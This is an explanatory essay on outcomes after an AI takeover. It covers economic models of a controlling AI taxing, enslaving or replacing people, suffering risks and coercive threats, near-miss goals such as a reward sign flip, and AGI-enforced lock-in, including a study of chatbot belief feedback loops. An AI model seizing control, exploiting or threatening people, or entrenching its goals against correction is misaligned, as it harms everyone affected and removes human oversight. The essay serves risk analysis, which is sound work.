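The AI prefers to tax if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S*(1 − *d*) + *ds*, which rearranges to

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets today by taking everything. The left-hand side is the later fall in its income, reduced by the discount factor.

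Suppose *S* = 100, *T* = 60 and *s* = 20. The condition becomes 80*d* ≥ 40, so the AI taxes people if *d* is at least 0.5. With *d* = 0.9, taxing is worth 600 and taking everything 280. With *d* = 0.3, taxing is worth about 86 and taking everything about 109, so the AI takes everything.

If a period is a year, the threshold of 0.5 is easy to meet, since an investor who discounts the future at 3% a year has a discount factor of about 0.97. Thompson expects an AI to be more patient than a person because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. But an AI could still expect a rival or a newer system to displace it, which would give it a reason to take what it can now.

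Taxation could leave people poor, since the AI would only have to let them keep enough to go on producing. Thompson adds that the AI might commit to a fixed tax rate, a cap on its share, or following a fair procedure before seizing anything. Rulers have sometimes accepted such limits so that their subjects would invest more. The AI would do so only if the extra output outweighed what it gave up.

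In Thompson's harshest case, an AI has a single chance to take from people and no stake in what they do later. He argues that people could protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which would leave almost nothing to steal. If the AI wanted more zinc, it would have to pay in advance. It would do so if *bE* ≥ *I*, where *E* is its gain from the trade, *I* is its gain from ignoring people and *b* is its discount factor for the wait. If *E* = 50 and *I* = 40, *b* must be at least 0.8.

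This amounts to a strike, and Thompson's argument depends on people being free to strike. His AI can take what people have made but cannot force them to make more. A real AI strong enough to ignore every government could presumably also use threats to force people back to the mine.

### When the AI does better without people

Thompson's result for trapped people depends on his assumption that *s* is smaller than *T*. He treats *s* as what the AI can still take from people after it has robbed them. But an AI that has taken everything also has the mines, land and power stations, which it could run with machines. It could then have more income without people than from taxing them.

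If *S* = 100 and *T* = 60 as before, but the AI earns *s* = 70 per period without people, the condition becomes 30*d* ≥ 40. Then *d* would have to be at least 1.33, which is impossible because a discount factor is below 1. The AI gets more by removing people both in the first period (100 instead of 60) and in every later period (70 instead of 60), so it has no reason to wait, however patient it is.

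In general, *d* must be at least (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*). The required patience rises quickly as the AI gets better at managing alone:

| Income per period after taking everything (*s*) | Lowest *d* at which the AI taxes people |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 0.89 |
| 59 | 0.98 |
| 60 or more | None below 1 |

Patience can even make people less safe. Suppose the AI loses 200 in the first period by replacing people with machines, then earns 70 in each later period. With *d* = 0.9, replacement is worth 430 and taxing is worth 600, so the AI keeps people. With *d* = 0.98, replacement is worth 3,230 and taxing is worth 3,000, so the more patient AI gets rid of them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. Once machines can do people's work at a lower cost, the AI no longer has to be impatient for that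 outcome to occur.

Thompson answers part of this objection in a footnote. He writes that even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, it might still want human workers because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of the AI's computing could produce either 10 kilograms of zinc or an engineering design worth 1,000 kilograms of zinc. A person who digs up one kilogram an hour is a far worse miner than the AI, but every ten hours of human digging free an hour of computing for design work. The AI therefore gains something from people's labour and has a reason to protect that gain.

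The footnote answers the claim that a superior AI could have no use for people, but it does not overcome Yudkowsky's objection that people's work may not be worth the resources needed to keep them alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises the same objection.

The AI might also not have to choose between mining and design, because it could build a simple digging machine that needed hardly any of its most valuable computing. A commenter on *Four futures for cognitive labor* similarly expects that building more AIs will meet even fast-growing demand for mental work with fewer resources than it takes to feed people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay about strong AI, adds that jobs could change too quickly for people to keep up. It also discusses how people could lose their jobs if they compete with AIs for something scarce, such as energy, which the economic case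 for continued human employment already recognises as a limit.

Thompson's model therefore best fits a period when an AI has won control but has not yet built machines to replace human workers. People would then have bargaining power, or at least value as property. The length of this period would depend on how quickly the AI could build robots and factories, which a patient AI might fund with its tax income.

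### Enslavement

In Thompson's terms, an AI enslaves people if it owns what they produce and does not pay them the market price for it. The same calculation applies to this "rational slave-owner" as to a rational autocrat. He argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased output over the long run, and would avoid torture to the extent that it reduced output. He calls the AI's self-interest a shield against gratuitous cruelty.

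An AI's interest in people's labour would give them little protection from cruelty that benefits the AI. If fear made people work harder than kindness did, an AI that gave their welfare no weight would frighten them. It would have little reason to feed those who could no longer work, unless abandoning them made the others less productive. It would look after a worker's health only if treatment took fewer resources than a replacement. The Atlantic slave trade carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and their owners' interest in their labour did not spare them terrible treatment.

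Better machines would probably end this kind of slavery. Industrialisation reduced the demand for forced labour because machines did the work more efficiently. That precedent is hopeful where people govern themselves and can find other ways to live, but an AI that kept people only for their labour would have no reason to keep them alive once machines replaced them.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have. It would have little reason to rob them, but its industry could still do them enormous damage. Thompson suggests that people might bribe it to do less damage, if both sides could define and enforce the terms without too much difficulty. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he argues that larger harms give people a stronger incentive to find a way to make such a deal.

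But people can desperately want to stop an AI from boiling the oceans and still have too little to offer it in return. If boiling the oceans were worth a million units to the AI and everything people could offer were worth a hundred, it would refuse the trade. A self-sufficient AI might value their offer at even less than a hundred. An AI beyond the reach of any government could also accept the offer and boil the oceans anyway. A deal might work with an AI that wanted something only people could provide, such as their approval, but that AI would not be self-sufficient.

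### Suffering on an astronomical scale

The goals of Thompson's AI do not depend on who does its work. If it replaced people with artificial workers that had feelings, its treatment of them would raise the same concern, possibly on a vastly larger scale.

Enslaving everyone alive today would be horrifying, but it would probably not exceed past suffering by enough to count as a suffering risk, because roughly a hundred billion people have lived and vast numbers of animals have suffered. A suffering risk would almost certainly involve new minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered severely, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

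They describe three kinds of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, at some point in time, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true across everyone who will ever live.

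A suffering risk could come true even in a future that is good on balance, because a galaxy in which 99.9% of minds thrived could still contain astronomical suffering.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are unintended consequences of some large project, agential s-risks come from powerful beings causing harm on purpose, and natural s-risks arise without anyone causing them. A misaligned AI could cause both incidental and agential suffering.

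### Suffering digital minds

Pain helps to guide animals' behaviour, and its evolution suggests that it may be a simple way to make a creature avoid damage. Sotala and Gloor argue that an AI building robots or software workers might give them something like pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. People evolved to feel empathy partly because they had to live together, and an AI with no equals might have no such reason to develop it.

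They also think such workers might feel pain but not pleasure. In the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as the urge to escape when afraid. Positive emotions encourage more open-ended behaviour, such as play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed for their tasks might find the specific responses useful but not the play. This argument is highly speculative because it applies a theory of human emotion to machines that nobody has designed.

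Bostrom raises a similar worry about uploaded people who do nothing but work. He argues that anxious or unhappy minds might sometimes be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his view depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being.

An AI might also cause suffering during research. It could simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. The AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

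An AI could cause all of this through indifference to suffering, but one that cared about only some minds could cause it too. An AI loyal only to humans might ignore pain in its own machinery. Even an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might accept suffering to expand into space sooner. According to one of Bostrom's estimates, each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than spend time designing ones that don't.

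### Threats

An AI could also create suffering to coerce someone who wanted to prevent it. For example, it might threaten to create a billion tormented minds unless a rival handed over some territory. If the rival refused, the AI might carry out the threat so that others would believe the next one. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that such threats involving living humans would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, although he considers them unlikely.

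Most threats of this kind need more than one powerful party, because a single AI with complete control would have nobody nearby to threaten. Competing AIs would have many opportunities to make such threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the dangers of many AIs interacting, and that measures designed for single systems will not necessarily prevent those dangers.

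Compassion can make an agent easier to coerce. Sotala and Gloor consider giving an AI a simple fallback goal that would take over if its main goal failed some safety check. If that fallback goal were to reduce suffering, which looks like a natural choice, any other AIs that existed could control the AI by creating suffering or threatening to.

Yudkowsky's proposed partial defence is to build the AI without a complete description of what people value. Such an AI would lack the information needed to work out which futures people would find worse than death. This would reduce the risk that an accident turns the AI towards such a future, or that a blackmailer gains anything by threatening to create one.

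### Goals that almost match human values

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would fill space with objects that feel nothing, apart from any minds it used along the way. If an AI had instead nearly learned what people value, it might create vast numbers of living minds but get something important wrong. The researcher Brian Tomasik examines these near misses in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering.

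In Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then works to bring about whatever people consider worst, and a more accurate description makes the outcome worse. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or other disorders. These minds would suffer far less intensely than the victims of SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to maximise their suffering.

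A small sign error of this kind has already happened. During the work behind OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code change reversed the reward used to train a language model. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty that kept the model's writing close to natural language, and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

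The damage was trivial, and the researchers could correct the mistake and train the model again. But the model's output was so bad because the ratings had described so clearly what people did not want, which supports one part of Tomasik's argument. The case does not show how often such a bug would get past the checks on a much more important system, or whether a more capable AI would let anyone correct it.

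Near misses complicate the case for making AI safer. The risk of a near miss would be almost zero with no alignment work, because the AI's goals would be nowhere near human ones, and zero with perfect alignment. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on. Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for someone who wants to teach an AI to oppose suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. The teaching could at most remove that millionth, so if it carried more than a one-in-a-million chance of SignFlip, it would do more harm than good on average.

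He says that he does not know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses are the greater danger. An AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds might understand people well enough to avoid the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating tormented animals if the results were useful.

An AI could also learn human values accurately and carry their faults into the future. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it could cause improper dreams. An AI that learned the values of that time might have put preventing such dreams above preventing pain. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) gives this route more weight. It treats uncontrolled AI with flawed human values as a separate category from misaligned AI, and argues that such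 an AI could preserve and amplify people's current moral blind spots. Its makers might approve of everything it did, so it would not be misaligned in the usual sense.

### Why the probability is so hard to estimate

Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability, but they give no figure for either probability. They support their claim by describing several ways astronomical suffering could happen, which is enough to justify studying the risk but not to establish how likely it is.

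Nobody knows what can suffer. If very simple programs can, an indifferent AI might create enormous numbers of suffering minds without noticing, but it might create few or none if suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of model of oneself. It is also unknown whether useful artificial minds would need to suffer. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving between better and worse states that are all pleasant.

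Suppose, as an illustration, that an AI has taken over and that astronomical suffering would then require three conditions: the AI builds vast numbers of digital workers, the workers are conscious, and their design makes them suffer. If the probability of each condition, given the earlier ones, could reasonably be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in eight. Observations of present AI systems do little to narrow this range, because there is no agreed test for suffering in a machine.

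The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, and the writer Ben West argues that people who cause it are mostly "not evil, just lazy". On his view, they would give up factory farming, for instance, if growing meat from cells became more efficient. But farmers slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals in 2012, many after lives in bad conditions, even though hardly anyone wished them harm. These examples also come from human societies, and an AI might lack both human cruelty and human sympathy.

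*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports several patterns in the answers that suggest a near-term risk of catastrophe for digital minds. It also notes that such a catastrophe could happen even if the overall outcome for digital minds is good, so a confident forecast that most of them will live well would not rule out terrible lives for trillions of others.

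## Lock-in of a bad order or of false beliefs

No human regime has kept its values and institutions fixed for very long, but advanced AI might make such lock-in possible. It could follow a takeover by misaligned AI, or a human ruler with obedient AIs might impose it. Some researchers also worry that ordinary chatbots could entrench false beliefs without anyone intending it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Forethought, a research organisation, released the paper on its site a year later.

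The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen sharply. This definition covers extinction, as well as rule by someone who could change course but reliably never will. Most of the paper's examples fit equally well under the narrower definition, in which later generations cannot change the feature.

### Why past regimes changed

Rulers die, and their successors often want different things. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also mention Anders Sandberg's estimate that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. If so, most would soon have lost power for other reasons. AI systems do not age, and AI-driven medicine might stop people from ageing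 too.

Foreign powers also bring regimes down. They ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government, or something with similar reach, would have no outside powers to overthrow or change it.

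Revolts and coups usually need help from inside the state, such as soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. A regime whose army and administration consisted of loyal AIs would not have this weakness. A revolt could then succeed only by overpowering the state, which would be close to impossible if the state controlled most of the world's machines.

New technology can also shift values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once a civilisation had made all the major inventions. It might become less important long before then if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a weak rival overtake it.

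Sandberg's figure suggests that removing one of these causes would not be enough. To last, a regime would have to deal with all of them, which would require it to preserve its goals, keep acting on them and stop anyone from interfering.

### Copying a goal without errors

Writing preserves a goal only roughly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as an upload of a founder or an AI that had discussed hard cases with the founders at length, and question it whenever a new problem came up.

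Stored data decays, but keeping several copies and taking a majority vote protects against this. Suppose that a computer stores the answer to a yes-or-no question in three places, and that each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies do. With *p* = 0.01, the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Five copies bring it down to about 0.001%. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and that modern error-correcting codes do much better than plain copying. Ordinary hardware is also far more reliable than one error in a hundred.

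The method depends on repairing the copies regularly. If the 1% is the chance that a copy goes wrong in a given year, and nobody checks, about half of all copies will be wrong after 70 years. A vote among three is then no better than a coin toss. If someone compares the copies every year and corrects any that disagrees with the other two, the chance that the wrong answer wins at any point in those 70 years is about 2%. Nine copies with yearly repair would have roughly a 1% chance of failing in a million years, and eleven copies about 0.04%.

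These figures also assume that the errors are independent. If a fire had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying every copy in a building, adding more copies to that building would not reduce the risk. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Distance does not help against a flaw that every copy has had from the start, such as bad training, because the copies will agree on the same wrong answer.

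### Carrying out the goal and holding off rivals

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes how such an institution might work. A world power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. All military and police robots obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AGI. As the working AIs learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI from storage to check that they are still loyal. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

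The scheme works only if people can give an AI the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would solve this problem, but take no position on whether anyone will solve it. They think that if people fail and keep building more capable systems, misaligned AIs would probably rule the world. Those AIs might then use the same methods to lock in their own goals, although they too would have to make sure that their successors shared those goals.

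The institution would also have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or escaping into space. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. The authors estimate that in 2022, renting enough computing to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. The world then had enough chips to watch only a few million people. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and two decades at those rates would bring the yearly price down to between $1 and $2,400. Those rates may not continue, because current chip designs are approaching physical limits. However, the authors doubt that an institution would need such close surveillance.

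A regime might not need to watch some populations. MacAskill expects that a ruler after AGI could design most new minds, and perhaps people's children, to approve of the regime, which would be an extreme version of Ord's desired dystopia.

Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger civilisation mainly by raising dust that blocks the sunlight plants need, but AIs could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. An alien civilisation could be at least as strong as the institution, but Finnveden and colleagues think first contact is probably billions of years away.

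They consider the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less certain that AIs would stay loyal. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without changing at all. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

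### Feasible, likely and bad

Finnveden and colleagues treat whether lock-in is feasible separately from whether it is likely, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal they could not later change.

They do offer one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, a civilisation that lasts long enough will probably enter one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability reaches 63% in a thousand years. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the chance stays fixed, since people who saw the danger could lower it. But keeping it low for ever would itself require very stable institutions.

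MacAskill goes further and thinks events with extremely long-lasting effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. Leaders have often tried to entrench their power or ideology. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Leaders with AGI could try to do the same with much better tools, and might hope to live long enough to benefit.

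Lock-in could happen in stages. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure itself for the next 20, then for 40, and so on. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in each stage. Its chance of surviving twenty stages, which cover more than ten million years, is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To have a good chance of lasting forever, it would also have to make each stage safer than the one before. The example assumes that every doubling is possible, which critics of lock-in dispute.

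Whether lock-in would be bad depends on what it preserves. A permanent ban on slavery, for example, might be welcome. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Under the narrow definition, such institutions would lock in the procedure for change but leave its results open. Finnveden and colleagues add that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse order from taking hold later.

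In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that permanently locking in today's best guesses, even with good intentions, could preserve errors that nobody can see yet.

### Drifting goals

Copying a goal perfectly does not guarantee that the AI will keep acting on it. The institution's AIs would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. Some AIs might store their goals separately from their knowledge. But human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought, which experience can alter. If AGI is similar, its goals might drift.

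Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could frequently reset most of its AIs to a tested version. AIs that had changed less could supervise those that needed long experience. For an important decision, the institution could consult many AIs with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority.

A vote corrects random drift just as it corrects random storage errors, but it does not correct drift that affects every AI alike. If the facts of a changed world lead all the AIs to the same new conclusion, they will vote for it, and supervisors who learn the same facts may agree with them. The authors concede that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

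A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any argument that seemed to change them, or halt philosophy altogether. At the extreme, it could also halt technological progress, leaving its AIs almost nothing new to learn. It is hard to show that such precautions would fail, but they would make the institution more fragile in another way. If it halted technological progress too early, it might never be able to leave the Earth, where complex life will probably die out within one or two billion years as the Sun changes.

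### Preserved words and changing meanings

Suppose an order guarantees each person one vote, and people later learn to copy themselves as software. Even if the rule is preserved perfectly, it does not settle whether each copy gets a vote. The founders never considered the question, and either answer would transform the order.

Finnveden and colleagues would put the question to a stored mind, restarted from its original state. But the mind would first have to learn what had happened since its creation, and its answer might depend on who briefed it and the order in which it heard the facts. They suggest starting many copies, briefing each one differently and letting them compare their conclusions. Less informed copies could also check whether better informed ones had broken a rule that they never wanted broken. This check can mislead, because a summary that leaves out one crucial fact can make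 a good decision sound terrible.

If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and avoid the subject in future. The authors argue that even an incoherent set of values could survive as long as nobody examined it closely. This supports the claim that the institution could be stable, but weakens the claim that it could stay faithful to a complicated goal in every situation, because an institution that always picks the safe option and then avoids the subject may last for millions of years without doing what its founders wanted.

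### Rivals

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values. Software does not die either, yet people keep altering it and it "consistently rots". He adds that many immortal beings could keep competing, so lock-in also requires one of them to take over the world. He is sceptical that a single AI could improve fast enough to do that.

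These examples show that a long life is not enough for stability, and Finnveden and colleagues accept this. Firms and cities have never been able to restart their founders or test every employee before each decision. Hanson's point about competition is harder to answer, because the paper mostly assumes that a dominant power already exists.

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no detailed technical report behind it, only informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel co-wrote, supplies much of what was missing.

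Karnofsky thinks technology could remove many sources of change: ageing, the turnover of generations, governments' limited control over daily life, and natural disasters. A society might also stop seeking improvement once little was left to improve. Competition between societies could continue, because governments of digital people could still attack or threaten each other, but he gives several reasons why it might end. Whoever developed advanced AI a few months before anyone else might gain the equivalent of centuries of technological progress. The great powers might divide the galaxy between them, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

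If competition continues, the future could still be predictable. The most productive and aggressive digital beings might gradually fill the galaxy and do little except work and fight for resources, without anyone having chosen this world or any central power maintaining it. Karnofsky also describes a third possibility, in which people deliberately protect diversity and the future stays open. He says he is far from confident in his reasoning, and that most of his series would still hold without lock-in. People would still have only one chance to shape the transition from a world they run to one run by something very different.

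Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting institution could survive rivals if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They also suggest that AGI might make such an agreement easier to reach, because countries that do not trust each other's promises could jointly build an AI with the goal of enforcing a compromise. Each side would have to verify that the AI really had that goal, which would require understanding the inside of AI systems far better than anyone does now. They remain most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage to a centralised world than to a divided one.

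Hanson also sees a danger in the proposed remedies. MacAskill would like humanity to delay irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while it reflects on its values, and this might require limits on competition between countries. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce those limits could lock in its own values. MacAskill does recognise a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in.

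### False beliefs without a ruler

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between people and language models. A company trains a model on what people write and on how they rate its answers. People consult the model and adopt some of the views it expresses. The company then trains the next version on their later writing and ratings, which reflect those views. This process would need no dominant power and no AI with goals of its own.

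Earlier experiments had found that chatbots can influence people's opinions. The new hypothesis is that this influence is part of a feedback loop, in which the model also learns from the opinions it has shaped. The company would treat users' judgements as independent evidence, and users would treat the model as an independent adviser, so each side would take its own opinions, repeated back by the other, as confirmation.

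Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that an idea becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. In their mathematical model, it means that a false belief becomes irreversibly entrenched. This is close to the narrow definition of lock-in, but the timescale could be much shorter than a million years.

### How double counting creates confidence

In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the average effect of a medicine. Each person takes a new measurement in every period, with some random error. A person who used only their own measurements would get steadily closer to the truth.

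Everyone also consults one AI, which combines the beliefs of all its users. A belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which measures confidence and equals one divided by the variance. To combine two beliefs, a person averages the estimates and gives more weight to the more precise one. Suppose that your own estimate is 50 with a precision of 4, and the AI's is 52 with a precision of 12. If you trust the AI enough to count half of its precision, your new estimate is

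(4 × 50 + 6 × 52) / (4 + 6) = 51.2

and your new precision is 10. This would be correct if the AI's information were independent of yours. But the AI has already counted your belief, and in the next period it will count your new one as well.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *λ*₁ the AI's trust in each user and *λ*₂ each user's trust in the AI. Trust of 0 means ignoring the other party, and trust of 1 means taking its stated precision at face value. False confidence passes from the users to the AI and back again, and each round trip multiplies it by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value if

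(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

and reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less.

Multiplying 100 users by a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives exactly 1. If both trust values are 0.2, the product is 4, and after ten round trips the group's initial confidence has grown about a million times, while real measurements have accumulated only in proportion to time. New evidence can then hardly move the estimate, so its early random errors remain.

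This threshold looks easy to cross with millions of users, but the authors note that people and systems tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The authors also leave out fact-checking and anything an AI learns independently of its users, both of which could bring the group's beliefs closer to the truth.

The theorem gives a zero probability of reaching *exactly* the true value. A group that settled on 50.01 when the answer was 50 would also count as locked in, so the theorem does not establish that the error is large. Lock-in in this model also lasts only while people go on trusting the AI too much. Under the same equations, if the product later fell from 4 to one quarter, the false confidence would shrink by a factor of four on each round trip, and fresh measurements would eventually outweigh it.

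### Simulated users

To see how the process might work with opinions, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users ask others to challenge their views. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

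In each round, the authority received the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end, around 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

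The instructions probably account for part of this result. They described the authority as an expert, told each simulated person how much to trust it, and limited opinions to fewer than ten words. They also required an unambiguous stance and ruled out answers such as "it's a complex issue", which would tend to push opinions away from the middle. The simulated people received no new facts and had no friends, newspapers or rival chatbot to consult. The simulations therefore show that the loop can produce agreement under favourable conditions. They provide little evidence of how often real people would behave this way, or whether they would keep their views when they met contrary evidence.

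### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through a website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Most of their tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected to morality, politics or religion.

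Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. For each pair, they find the smallest branch that contains both concepts and divide the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch. If *R* is the average of these ratios and *T* is the size of the tree, then

diversity = 1 − log *R* / log *T*

In a tree of a million concepts, an average ratio of 1,000 gives a diversity of 0.5. If no two concepts share a branch smaller than the whole tree, the average ratio is 1 and diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

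The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

They then tested whether diversity began to fall faster when the site switched to a new version of a model, which its maker had presumably trained on more recent human data. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test, and each bend was significant at the 5% level. The evidence was weakest for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, where four of the five alternative measures showed no significant downward bend and one of those four bent upwards.

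A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time and habits of use. The table shows the change after each version update as a fraction of the standard deviation that the analysis left unexplained, calculated from the paper's regression results. This puts all six measures on roughly the same scale.

| Measure of diversity | Change per update | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
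| Lineage, all concepts | −0.04 | 0.495 |
| Lineage, without automated messages | −0.04 | 0.353 |
| Lineage, moral, political and religious concepts | −0.12 | 0.070 |
| Depth in the tree, same concepts | −0.001 | 0.983 |
| Spread across topics, same concepts | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, same concepts | −0.14 | 0.030 |

All six estimates are negative but small, and only two are statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Neither would be significant under the strictest correction for testing six measures, which lowers the threshold to about 0.8%. That correction is harsh here because the measures overlap, but the main measure misses even the 5% threshold. The authors describe the support for their hypothesis as moderate.

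They also say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people use it for by being better at some tasks or refusing more requests. The GPT-4 data also has a four-month gap. They did not observe any company training a model on these users' beliefs. They assume that WildChat resembles the wider use of ChatGPT, from which later versions could have learned.

### From narrower chats to permanent beliefs

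Lineage diversity measures the range of subjects that people bring up, not their opinions on them. Two users who argue opposite sides of abortion may mention the same concepts. A community could therefore discuss fewer subjects while disagreeing more, or come to agree on everything while discussing as many subjects as before. The conversations also don't show whether anyone came to believe something false.

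A fall in diversity is at most an early sign of the process that Qiu and colleagues describe. Permanent lock-in would require people to keep their mistaken beliefs despite seeing good evidence against them, and to have no realistic way of regaining the alternatives. Researchers cannot establish either condition from a year of chats. The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo users also suggests that chatbots may sometimes broaden what people talk about, perhaps because users discover new things to do with them.

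The closest precedent is research on recommendation algorithms. Some experiments have found that these systems trap people among views they already hold and others have found the opposite. Reviews have not settled the matter, so the research is a reason for caution about predicting either outcome for chatbots. A chatbot with over a billion users could shift all their beliefs in the same direction, whereas a personalised feed divides people into groups. But personalising chatbots might not solve the problem, because in the mathematical model a single user and a single AI can reinforce each other's mistakes.

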